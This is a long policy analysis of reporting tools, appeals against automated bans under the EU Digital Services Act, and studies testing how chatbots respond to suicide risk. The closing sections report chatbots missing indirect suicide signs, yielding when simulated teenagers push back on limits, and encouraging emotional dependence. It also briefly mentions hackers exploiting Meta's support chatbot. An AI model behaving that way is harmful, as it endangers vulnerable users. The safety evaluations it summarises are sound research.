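- People will reach the reporting tool in two clicks, compared with 11 to 20 before.
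- Meta will fill in the name and web address for people who are logged in.
- People will be able to choose a common category, such as fraud or illegal goods, and will not have to write a legal explanation.
- Meta will clearly separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules.
- It will remove language that the Commission called "emotionally manipulative", including the suggestion to consult a lawyer.

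These are good changes, and nearly all of them move work from the person reporting content to the company that already has the information. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as saying that people "no longer need to click up to 20 times".

The number of clicks might matter because small losses at each one add up. If 5% of people gave up at each click (an invented figure), 90% would remain after two clicks, 57% after 11 and 36% after 20. Real people do not leave at a constant rate, though, and the completion figures from Bejar's time at Facebook suggest that irrelevant steps put them off more than relevant ones.

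Choosing a ready-made category such as "fraud" is much easier than writing a legal argument, and for an obvious scam it may be all that Facebook needs. But it would do little for the baker, whose notice gives Facebook actual knowledge only if it contains some evidence, so people with complicated cases still need a text box.

The case has also been slow, with Meta's deadline falling at the end of March 2027, almost three years after the Commission opened proceedings. Meta avoided a fine over these tools because the Commission accepted its commitments, but it can still be fined if it breaks them. Nobody yet knows whether the new tools lead to more reports or more removals. Meta could make that much easier to judge by publishing the figures Bejar asks for on drop-out and action taken, from before and after the change.

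Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission accused Meta of another failure over reporting. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which the Commission believes number in the millions and have received billions of views in the EU. One complaint is that Meta did not give adequate reporting tools even to users who had spotted the scams.

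The Commission suggests that Meta should make it easy for people to report suspected scam advertisements in bulk. Bulk reporting of ordinary posts would help people who organise false reports, but it is safer for advertisements because the platform can investigate the customer who paid for them. The Commission also wants Meta to verify its advertisers' identities. These findings are preliminary too, and Meta can still contest them. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

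### An experiment with AI help

A language model seems well suited to reading a post and suggesting the right provision from a long list of criminal provisions. Sekwenz and colleagues tested this with 450 people in Germany. The AI assisted people before they submitted a report, so the experiment concerns intake, not sorting reports or deciding on them.

Each participant looked through a simulated feed of ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. The illegal posts were two versions of one of four kinds of offence: displaying a banned symbol, publicly inciting crime, inciting hatred or selling drugs. To report a post, participants chose a provision from a list modelled on Facebook's, marked the legal elements that applied, cited evidence from the post and recommended an action, such as removal.

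The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 150:

- The unaided group had the list of provisions and no AI help.
- The single-suggestion group saw one provision already highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it.
- The arguments group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

Both AI groups received good help on one illegal post and bad help on the other. For the bad help, the researchers deliberately chose wrong provisions. Some were closely related to the correct one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. Others were related but too broad, or had nothing to do with the post. In the arguments group, the wrong provision came with the stronger supporting arguments.

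| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

When the AI was wrong, more than half of the people given a single suggestion chose the wrong provision. The share was 28 percentage points lower among people given the arguments, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The arguments helped most when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one. When the AI suggested something irrelevant, people given a single suggestion often noticed the mistake anyway.

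When the AI was right, the single suggestion did slightly better, but the difference of 4.7 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence that it was faster is also thin, because one statistical test just reached the usual threshold for significance and another just missed it.

Which design is better depends on how often the AI is wrong, and in the experiment it was wrong half the time. Let e be the AI's error rate. People with a single suggestion choose correctly with probability

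0.867 × (1 − e) + 0.460 × e,

and people with arguments do so with probability

0.820 × (1 − e) + 0.740 × e.

The two are equal when e is about 0.14, so on these figures the arguments are better if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. The true break-even point could be quite different, because the figures for a correct AI are so close. A current model may well be wrong less often than that on posts as plain as these. But it would probably make more mistakes on hard posts, so a platform could show the arguments only when the model's confidence is low. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest much the same.

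The accuracy tests compare the two AI groups with each other, not with the unaided group. They cannot show whether either kind of help is better than none, which a platform would want to know before adding an AI assistant.

### Better categories, but no better reasons

Two trained raters also scored participants' written explanations from 1 to 5 on coverage of the legal elements, proportionality and depth of reasoning, and overall quality. The three groups did not differ reliably on any of these scores, and the largest gap between any two groups was 0.17 points.

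The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that the single suggestion "can degrade" people's explanations compared with unaided reporting. The unaided group's average scores were slightly lower than the single-suggestion group's on all four measures, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that AI will make legal notices easy. Article 16 requires reporters to explain why the material is illegal, but not to name a section of the criminal code. The arguments improved reporters' choice of provision but left the required explanation about the same. Choosing the right provision is still useful, because a wrong one may send the report to the wrong queue, but the platform could use the same AI to choose it after the report arrives.

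The explanations may have had little room to improve. The form made everyone mark legal elements and cite evidence, which could have raised the quality in all three groups. Participants could also more than double their pay by choosing accurate categories and writing good explanations, an incentive Facebook users don't have. Sekwenz and colleagues propose an assistant that points out gaps in what a person has written and asks for the missing elements. This would be close to the short form with one added question in the invented example of a thousand harmed people, and it should be tested separately.

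### What the experiment leaves out

The researchers recruited 489 people and excluded 39 because of technical problems or because they had reported a harmless post. The exclusions make the accuracy figures easier to interpret, but they also remove the false alarms. The published comparison therefore cannot show whether an assistant that makes reporting easier might lead people to report more posts that break no law.

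The researchers tried to measure whether people asked for too harsh a response. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of the arguments group and 81% of the single-suggestion group chose a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, but the difference was not statistically reliable. These choices are also hard to call excessive, because the posts were illegal and removal is the normal remedy. Suspending an account over one post is more questionable, but the measure counts both actions as severe.

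The researchers also counted how many people sent the report down an "out of scope" route when the AI suggested an irrelevant provision for a post, but this measure failed. Only two of 44 people in the single-suggestion group and none of the 50 in the arguments group took that route. Each of these posts had a correct category on the list, so people had good reason not to call it out of scope. Sekwenz and colleagues attribute the result to a limitation of the measurement or the interface.

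The feed was also much simpler than real life. Participants were not the targets of the posts, and they knew their task was to find something to report. A person who has just read a threat against their family may be less patient than the participants were with arguments for and against five provisions of the criminal code.

### Text boxes and the feeling of being heard

Platforms face the same choice between menus and free text for ordinary flags, which report breaches of a platform's own rules. Meta announced in 2025 that it would rely more on such reports from users and keep its automated detection mainly for illegal or very severe material.

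*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) compared 54 designs for a flag. The designs differed in their menu (no categories, broad categories, or broad categories with subcategories), in how much detail they gave about the platform's rules (three levels), in whether they included a text box, and in whether they told people that a human would review the flag, that an automated moderator would, or nothing about who would review it. In May 2024, 2,936 American adults each chose one of seven offensive or fraudulent posts and flagged it using one of the designs.

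The text box had the clearest effect. It raised people's average rating of how fully they could express their objections from 4.94 to 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7. It also made flagging feel slightly more demanding, with an average of 3.86 compared with 3.66. People who had the box were about as willing to flag again as people who did not.

More detailed categories brought no clear benefit. Without a text box, having some categories made people feel better able to express themselves, but adding subcategories did not improve this further. With a text box, the menu made no reliable difference. This counts against long menus like Facebook's list of German provisions, at least as a way of letting people say what is wrong.

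One reason may be that harmful posts do not fit neatly into one category. Participants most often chose a post that advertised a sexual video of a named person and included a racist insult. In their written suggestions, 90 people asked for a way to select several reasons at once. One of them could report a post only as hate speech, though they also considered it harassment.

Showing people the platform's rules made the process seem more transparent. Telling them whether a human or a machine would review the flag did not reliably change how fair the process seemed. Some participants had strong preferences, with 61 asking for human reviewers and 24 for automated ones. In their suggestions, participants most often asked for prompt reviews and news of the outcome, which Article 16 already requires for legal notices.

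The process was a simulation, and no moderator read what these people wrote. They still felt more heard, after a prompt told them that their answer would help with the review. A platform could get the same improvement in satisfaction from a text box that it ignores. The survey did not measure whether reports with text lead to more correct decisions, which would be a better test. It also leaves out 496 people who quit partway through, some of whom may have found their design too much trouble.

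### Reporting without seeing the screen

Some people cannot get as far as the reporting menu. In the study *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*, researchers watched 15 blind or low-vision people in New Jersey try to report posts and use other safety tools on Facebook and X. All used iPhones with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, which speaks each item aloud as the user swipes through the screen. Most had years of experience with VoiceOver, but only two had ever reported or blocked anyone.

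Finding the report option was often the hardest part. Both platforms put it in a menu behind three small dots. When Jessica, one of the participants, opened an offensive Facebook post and swiped forward through it, VoiceOver never announced that menu. She could reach it only by swiping backwards from the "Back" button, which is not an obvious thing to try. Participants with some remaining sight had trouble seeing the faint dots. On Facebook group pages, the dots failed the standard test for contrast against five of the six default cover photos.

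After people chose to report a post on Facebook, a panel with the next options slid up from the bottom of the screen, but VoiceOver did not move to it. When they touched the upper part of the screen, they heard only "Dim background". All eight Facebook participants who relied on VoiceOver had this problem at least once, and a few had to start again.

Choosing a category caused further trouble. On X, Grant tapped the wrong reason, found no back button, and had to restart the report. VoiceOver read out each category's name and description, then repeated both, and one participant mistook the repetition for another category. VoiceOver also did not confirm people's selections.

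Several participants also resented having to classify the abuse. "Why do I have to do it? Isn't it their job?" asked Vasu, a 66-year-old Facebook user. But he had praised the range of options, which made the process seem legitimate to him. Jessica liked the questions because they suggested that Facebook took reports seriously. People may accept a fair number of questions if they can finish them and believe they serve a purpose.

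Users also want to know how long reporting will take. Adriana, another Facebook user, wanted a label such as "Step 1 of 3" so that she could judge whether reporting a post was worth the effort. By the third page she was annoyed and said she would leave the report unfinished.

A study of fifteen people from one American state cannot show how common these problems are across Europe, and this one looked at ordinary reports, not legal notices. But most of the faults were in the apps and would affect anyone who uses them with VoiceOver. Counting clicks can miss such faults. A sighted person can reach a button in two clicks, while a blind person may have to swipe through a dozen items before each one, or never hear the button announced. Meta could keep its promise to the Commission and still leave blind users unable to send a notice. The Commission should have people with screen readers test the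 new tools before it accepts that they are easy to use.

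## Appeals against automated account bans

A user whom a platform has wrongly banned has to convince it that it made a mistake, whereas someone who files an Article 16 notice is asking it to act against another person's post. The platform knows what triggered the ban but may not tell the user.

During 2025, people around the world complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook and Instagram, often accusing them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several of their cases. Over 36,000 people signed a petition about the bans. In June 2025, Meta admitted that it had banned some Facebook Groups by mistake but denied a wider problem.

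### From the ban to the restored account

The BBC reported that Instagram had suspended Lucia (not her real name), a 21-year-old from Texas, under its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, without telling her which post had broken the policy. She wondered whether its software had misjudged a photo of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. She had also sent videos to her younger sister. Nobody else in the BBC's story knew which post was to blame either. In WMAR's *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook*, Amy Kline, a private tutor, could describe the accusation against her only as "Child violations or exploitation, something like that".

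In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process did not let people in the EU explain why they disagreed or attach evidence. A reviewer of such an appeal learns only that the user objects. For example, if a user was banned over a photo of a friend in a bikini, the most useful fact would be the friend's age, but the user can't state it on a form without a text box.

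Users suspected that software also decided their appeals, and said they could reach a person only by paying for Meta Verified, a subscription. Meta did not comment on this. But a human reviewer can easily repeat the software's mistake if they have only the information it had. In May, Instagram banned Ryan, a former teacher from London, over alleged child exploitation. He spent a month appealing, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and upheld the ban. Instagram restored his account at the end of July and apologised.

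Some people finally got their accounts back through a journalist. Instagram restored Lucia's account, without explanation, about seven hours after the BBC raised it with Meta's press office. Yassmine Boussihmed, who owns a dress shop in the Netherlands, lost an account with over 5,000 followers in April and got it back the week the BBC asked about it. Five minutes later, Instagram suspended her personal account again. Hours after the BBC asked about Ryan, Meta banned him from Instagram for a second time and from Facebook for the first time. The press office can apparently reverse a decision without fixing what caused it.

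### What people lose

Boussihmed lost clients as well as her followers. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, spent 12 days cut off from the private Facebook groups where patients support each other and compare treatments. Ryan worried that the police would knock on his door.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for such reports on a much larger scale, using a language model to find and sort about 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model classified 19,690 posts under wrongful bans and 22,796 under a lack of human help or appeal. Losses in the first category include paid subscriptions, conversation histories and access to platforms that people need for work. The second category covers people who can't get past automated support to reach someone who could settle a dispute.

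In one post, which the researchers paraphrased, a paid data labeller believed an AI tool had mistaken their eye movements for cheating. They had ADHD and often looked away while concentrating. They emailed to explain, but the company would not reactivate their account.

These counts cannot be used to calculate a rate of wrongful bans, because nobody knows how many banned people post on Reddit and nobody checked whether the bans were wrong. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male and American. When the researchers checked a sample of the posts the model had selected as describing AI harm, about three in ten did not describe any.

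### Millions of appeals

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025. Instagram banned 43.7 million accounts in those six months, and software carried out 92% of the bans. Most of the bans were for breaking "account integrity" rules, which cover fake accounts, among other things.

| Reason for ban | Accounts banned | Appeals | Accounts restored | Restored per 100 appeals |
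|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 37.2 million | 8.5 million | 2.9 million | 34 |
| Fraud and deception | 171,000 | 89,000 | 45,000 | 50 |
| All other reasons | 6.4 million | 3.3 million | 1.7 million | 51 |
| Total | 43.7 million | 11.9 million | 4.6 million | 39 |

Ordinary appeals work for many people. Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts, and very few of their owners can have had help from a journalist. People write to the BBC when an appeal has failed, so press coverage is a poor guide to how often appeals succeed.

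The same numbers suggest that mistakes are not rare. The "other reasons" row, which should include bans for child exploitation, shows about one restored account for every four banned. The comparison is rough because some of the restored accounts were banned before January. Also, a restored account does not always mean the ban was a mistake, and people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

Meta prefers a different measure of accuracy, the share of automated actions that it later overturns, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. It acknowledges that this is only a rough guide because it does not correct every error. The measure has the same flaw as the upheld-report rate in the example of a thousand harmed people. If a wrongly banned user gives up on the appeal, the ban counts as correct, so a worse appeal form would make the software look more accurate. Meta also uses how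 many appeals succeed to detect faults in its software, and a form that deters appeals would weaken that check too.

Half of all appeals from account owners and people who had posted content got a decision within 54 minutes. Meta's staff handle every Article 16 notice by hand, and they took a median of 29 hours to act on one. The difference suggests that many appeals get at most a quick look from a person.

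### Reasons and a right to appeal

The DSA tries to even things up in two steps. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account for breaking the law or its own rules to send them a *statement of reasons*. This has to include:

- what the restriction is and how long it lasts;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether the platform used automated means to detect the problem or make the decision;
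- the law or rule the user broke, and why the platform thinks so;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The DSA requires the statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and to let the user challenge the ban effectively. A notice that names only "child sexual exploitation" seems to fall well short of this. The DSA protects people in the EU, so Boussihmed could rely on it, but Lucia and Ryan could not.

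Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The complaints system must help people submit precise and adequately supported complaints. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. That wording does not specify how long a person must spend on each case, or whether someone must read it from the beginning.

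The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta concerned this second step. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that the Commission received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, and that a Commission official said people with a blocked Facebook page had great difficulty appealing. The Commission never made the finding final. Instead, Meta agreed to add a text box to its appeals and let people attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). This is one of the commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026.

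A text box would help Lucia much less than it would help someone who knows what they did, because she might use all three files to defend the wrong photograph. The changes that The Brussels Times lists do not include a more specific notice, and without one, users will often have to guess what to write.

### Going to an outside body

If the platform rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets people in the EU take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users and takes 65 days on average.

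The Centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to the ban and checks whether it broke the platform's rules. This can work well. When TikTok banned a Romanian user for hate speech, the Centre looked at the post, found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended restoring it, which TikTok did. In a Dutch case, the post praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the Centre agreed with TikTok's ban.

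Appeals Centre Europe usually doesn't see the content behind the account bans it is asked to review. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests to review bans, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 were within its scope, and it obtained the content in fewer than 150 of those. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, even though the user had given all the details the platforms had agreed were enough. In other cases they sent only the user's profile bio.

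When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default, but the user may still have no account. A platform loses little by withholding the evidence, and if it sends it, an outsider may say that the ban was wrong.

Making default decisions binding would restore many accounts that deserved their bans. When the Centre saw the content, it overturned only 35% of account bans. The share of wrongful bans across all appeals could be higher, because platforms may choose to document their strongest cases. A fine for failing to send the content would put pressure on the platform without letting offenders back in.

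The Centre also does not take disputes about child sexual abuse material or hacked accounts, so people whom Meta accuses over such material may be unable to use it. According to The Next Web (2026), hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. In Europe, both exclusions would have applied to her case.

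### Giving the accused a part in the inquiry

In an *inquisitorial* legal system, the judge leads the investigation and gathers the evidence. In an *adversarial* system, the two sides gather and present the evidence, and the judge mainly makes sure they do so fairly. Most courts mix the two.

In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to Discord, a chat platform where volunteers moderate their own communities. They interviewed five moderators and seven users, and found that moderators mostly worked like inquisitorial judges, collecting the evidence themselves and deciding whom to ask. One moderator said that notices to punished users named the rule but not the message that broke it. Another said that a user who objected had to open a ticket to find out more.

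People tend to see an adversarial process as fairer, and it gives each side a strong reason to look for evidence that a busy moderator would miss. Research on whether it produces more accurate decisions is mixed. People may hide messages that hurt their case or send edited screenshots, and an online community can do little to punish them because they can open a new account. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid in which moderators keep control but users get more say. For example, the accused could learn more about the case when this is unlikely to expose the person who reported them.

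Twelve interviews about volunteer moderators are weak evidence about Meta, but the idea fits its bans quite well. Meta detects the offence, investigates it and judges the appeal, so a banned user depends on Meta even more than a Discord user depends on a moderator. When software finds the post, there is also no reporter to protect. A hybrid appeal could show Lucia the photograph and ask how old the two women in it were. A reviewer could still look at the rest of her account and doubt her answer.

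### The case against detailed reasons

Platforms reply that detailed reasons help offenders avoid detection. Meta describes three main kinds of detection software, and the argument applies to each. One kind limits how fast an account can act, and a spammer who learns the limit can stay just below it. Another looks for near-copies of banned images, and someone who learns which image triggered the match can alter it. The third uses AI to judge new material, and people can test it by posting variations until one gets through. In child abuse cases, a detailed notice might also warn a suspect before the police arrive.

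This is a good argument for keeping the detection method secret, but a weaker one against naming the post, since the user already knows what they posted. An offender with a hundred illegal posts would learn something from being told which one Meta found, but that knowledge is less useful once the whole account is banned. Article 17 already makes an exception for deceptive commercial material sent in bulk, so most spammers have no right to an explanation. Meta can also give more specific notices, and now does so for people whose content it removes after formal government reports, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*. It made this change on the advice of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and is now urging clearer enforcement and fairer appeals for account bans too.

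Police investigations are the hardest case. When a platform has referred an account to the police, it could delay giving the user details for a limited time and have a specialist review the ban in the meantime. Meta can also reasonably suspend accounts on fairly weak evidence when missing a case could mean that a child is abused. But a low threshold produces more false alarms, so these users have to get a better appeal process, and at present they seem to get one of the worst.

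The other reply is that there are too many appeals for people to read. The 11.9 million Instagram appeals come to about 66,000 a day. If each took ten minutes, and reviewers spent six hours a day, five days a week on cases, Meta would need about 2,600 reviewers. That is a third of the roughly 7,900 it listed for the EU's official languages in 2025, across Facebook and Instagram. Limiting the ten-minute reviews to bans for reasons other than account integrity and fraud would cut the number to about 700, which a company of Meta's size could surely afford.

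Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, cites Meta's reports as showing that the company's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to 5,900 as it shifts the work to AI. The Next Web quotes a Meta representative as saying that AI is helping the company make fewer enforcement mistakes. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts that journalists had flagged. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, since they should be better at telling a 21-year-old woman in a bikini from a child, but correcting the mistakes they do make would still require information from her.

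An automated support system that honest users can easily persuade may also be easy for thieves to persuade. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. Meta therefore has good reason to require proof of identity before it returns an account. Most people can provide that proof, but no one can disprove an accusation unless Meta tells them what it is.

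## Indirect signs of suicide risk in chatbot conversations

Unlike someone appealing a ban, who knows they are making an appeal, a teenager who tells a chatbot that they are a burden to everyone may not see this as reporting anything, and may not have decided whether they want help. The chatbot still acts as the gatekeeper, because it judges how serious the message is and chooses a response, usually without anyone else seeing the conversation.

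*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots on simulated teenagers. When the teenagers showed signs of suicide risk without mentioning suicide, the chatbots failed to respond safely in 52% of cases (225 of 435). Chatbots respond much more reliably to plain statements. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which each user began by stating a wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations. The two tests scored different things, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to how much less reliably chatbots respond to indirect signs.

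### What a chatbot can do

A chatbot can acknowledge the danger by naming it, ask about it directly, give a crisis contact or alert another person. A general expression of sympathy does not count as acknowledging the danger.

Asking directly whether a person is thinking about suicide, or whether they are safe right now, probably reduces how much they must specify more than anything else a chatbot can do. Someone who can't bring themselves to raise the subject may still manage to answer a yes-or-no question. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites clinical research showing that asking does not plant the idea of suicide and may even reduce suicidal thoughts.

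*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score 90 simulated conversations with three chatbots. In half of them, the chatbot failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe when it should have.

A crisis contact is easy to give, but the user then has to call or text a stranger. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that ending a conversation with a hotline number may not be adequate support by clinical standards. Clinicians can instead make a *warm handoff*, connecting the person directly to the next source of care. Alerting a relative or the emergency services requires nothing more of the user but may go against their wishes.

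### Matched conversations with simulated teenagers

Twelve clinicians helped design *SAFE-Teen*, which has 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. Mock and colleagues expanded these into 983 variants that differ in how much the teenager reveals, whether they accept help, and how they react when the chatbot refuses a request. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. When a conversation reached a choice, such as whether to accept an offer of help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply. This produced 32,555 conversations, and another model scored them on 22 safety criteria.

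Each of the 435 cases of indirect risk is one chatbot's result on one scenario, and a chatbot failed a scenario if it failed in any variant. The failure rate in a single conversation is therefore probably lower than 52%.

The researchers also ran every scenario with a *system prompt*, a set of hidden instructions to the chatbot, which included the user's age range and instructions to put safety first, encourage support from trusted people, and direct teenagers in immediate danger to emergency help. The failure rate across all criteria fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and the rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the prompt did not help with indirect suicide risk or self-harm, where the failure rates were still 52% and about 75%.

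The likely reason is that an instruction about what to do in an emergency doesn't help if the chatbot fails to detect the emergency. The scoring may also hide small improvements, because the indirect-risk criterion allows only a pass or a fail. On emotional dependence, which allows a partial pass, many replies moved up from a fail to a partial pass.

Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying, which gives some idea of where they went wrong. At the start of a conversation, the reasoning treated a warning sign as a safety concern 69% of the time. It mentioned nearly all the other signs but didn't connect them to a risk. The share of signs treated as a safety concern was 79% after a partial disclosure and 89% after a full one, so stating the danger plainly seems to help.

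Identifying a risk did not guarantee a safe reply. Across the safety criteria, 66% of replies failed when the reasoning did not mention the risk, 58% failed when it included the risk but only some of the necessary steps, and 14% failed when it included the risk and every necessary step. The lower failure rate in the last group may partly reflect easier cases.

### When the teenager says no

Chatbot failures depend on more than how openly teenagers speak. *SAFE-Teen* found that failures on five criteria changed more when teenagers declined help or challenged a limit than when they disclosed less. The five were helping with substance misuse, diagnosing a mental health condition, giving medication advice, encouraging emotional dependence, and diagnosing a physical illness.

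Without the teen-aware prompt, chatbots' failure rates rose when users pushed back on a limit. The rise was largest for substance misuse and for diagnosing a mental health condition, at about 12 percentage points each. It was 7.3 points for diagnosing a physical illness, 8.8 for emotional dependence and 9.7 for medication advice. When users declined outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it.

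This is good evidence that a chatbot's safety depends on more than how clearly the user describes the problem, but it does not settle the question for indirect suicide risk, which is not one of the five criteria. A chatbot usually fails on those criteria by giving in to a request, so it makes sense that pressure has a large effect. I expect missing information to matter more for indirect suicide risk, because there the chatbot fails by overlooking something.

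The design may also understate the effect of holding back, because the simulated teenager brought up the missing fact later even if the chatbot never asked for it, which a real teenager might not do.

A teenager's refusal can still affect how a chatbot responds when the subject is suicide. In 6% of the cases where Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning, the chatbot identified a risk but deliberately skipped or delayed a necessary step, almost always because the teenager had already said no.

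Nepal and colleagues tested this by having the user decline outside help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. But persistence alone is a poor measure of care. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help.

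Only 2.0% of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged outside help asked why the user was refusing it. Someone who can't afford a therapist needs a different suggestion from someone who is afraid of the police, and repeating the same hotline number does little to help either of them.

### Earlier tests

In 2025, researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. They put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones, according to the 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*. Euronews (2025) reported that the chatbots were inconsistent on intermediate-risk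 questions, such as requests for guidance for someone with suicidal thoughts. However, the study rated the risk of each question, and a person in danger can ask a low-risk question.

Judd and colleagues studied what people disclose about themselves. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model roughly comparable to GPT-4o mini. Each message introduced one of seven known risk factors, and the participants scored 829 replies.

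In the first turn, the model had an estimated 85% chance of acknowledging the risk if the client mentioned past self-injury, but only a 27% chance if the client mentioned past suicidal thoughts, even though both are established risk factors. The odds of acknowledgement rose by about 62% for every two further turns, as clients disclosed more.

But the model also became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. For a client who mentioned self-injury, the chance of an invitation fell from about 5% in the first turn to 0.8% in the seventh. Judd and colleagues worry that people will take this as a sign of stigma and stop looking for help. These results come from one older model, so they don't establish how common the pattern is now.

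### When the message contains everything

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 psychiatric cases, some about suicide and others about conditions such as psychosis or eating disorders. They gave each chatbot every fact it needed in one message, which removed the problem of missing information. The chatbot then chose between routine care, an assessment within a week, an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate help.

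The chatbots gave too low a priority to 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often recognised in these cases that the person was getting much worse, but cited the absence of active suicidal intent, violence or another standard sign of an emergency. A full account could therefore still be given too low a priority if it lacked such a sign.

Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 recommended more urgent care than necessary, and the chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to make this error more often. The chatbots mostly agreed on which cases were more urgent, so in terms of the threshold formula, their estimates of p were similar but their thresholds for action differed. Adjusting the thresholds improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies.

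Like the long form's results in the example of a thousand harmed people, these results cover only people who manage to explain everything. The median message was 564 words long, and few people in a crisis will write that much.

### Companion chatbots

Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, so people may confide in them more readily than in a general chatbot. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds in 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. It tested Replika, three characters on Character.AI and four general chatbots. Six simulated users, from a teenager to an elderly widow, talked to each chatbot. In each conversation, the user had either suicidal thoughts but no plan or an explicit suicide plan.

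An AI judge scored whether the replies matched the seriousness of what the user had said. It also counted harmful behaviours, such as playing down the danger or agreeing with hopeless beliefs.

| Chatbot | Risk fully recognised, thoughts only | Risk fully recognised, explicit plan | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% | 85.0–92.5% |
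| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100.0% | 76.7% | 10.0% |

Several chatbots did worse when the user was more explicit. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because missing a single message about a plan ruled out full recognition. But Grok recognised most of the risks and still behaved harmfully repeatedly, and Replika reached five harmful behaviours in 76.7% of its conversations. Liao and colleagues reported crisis-referral coverage of 82.9% for the general chatbots and 5.4% for the companion apps, where speaking more plainly would have done little to help most users.

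### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users who are supposed to hint at suicide risk may not do so. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians' ratings of how much the user disclosed matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. The clinicians found the users' way of communicating "somewhat realistic". Mock and colleagues checked more carefully that their simulated teenagers followed the script. Clinicians rated a sample of those conversations for realism, but no adolescents did.

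These tests measure what chatbots write to simulated users, so they can't show whether a reply would lead a real person to feel dismissed, call a helpline or die. Nobody knows how many people each kind of reply would help. Most of the tests also used a developer interface, which can leave out safety features that a consumer app adds.

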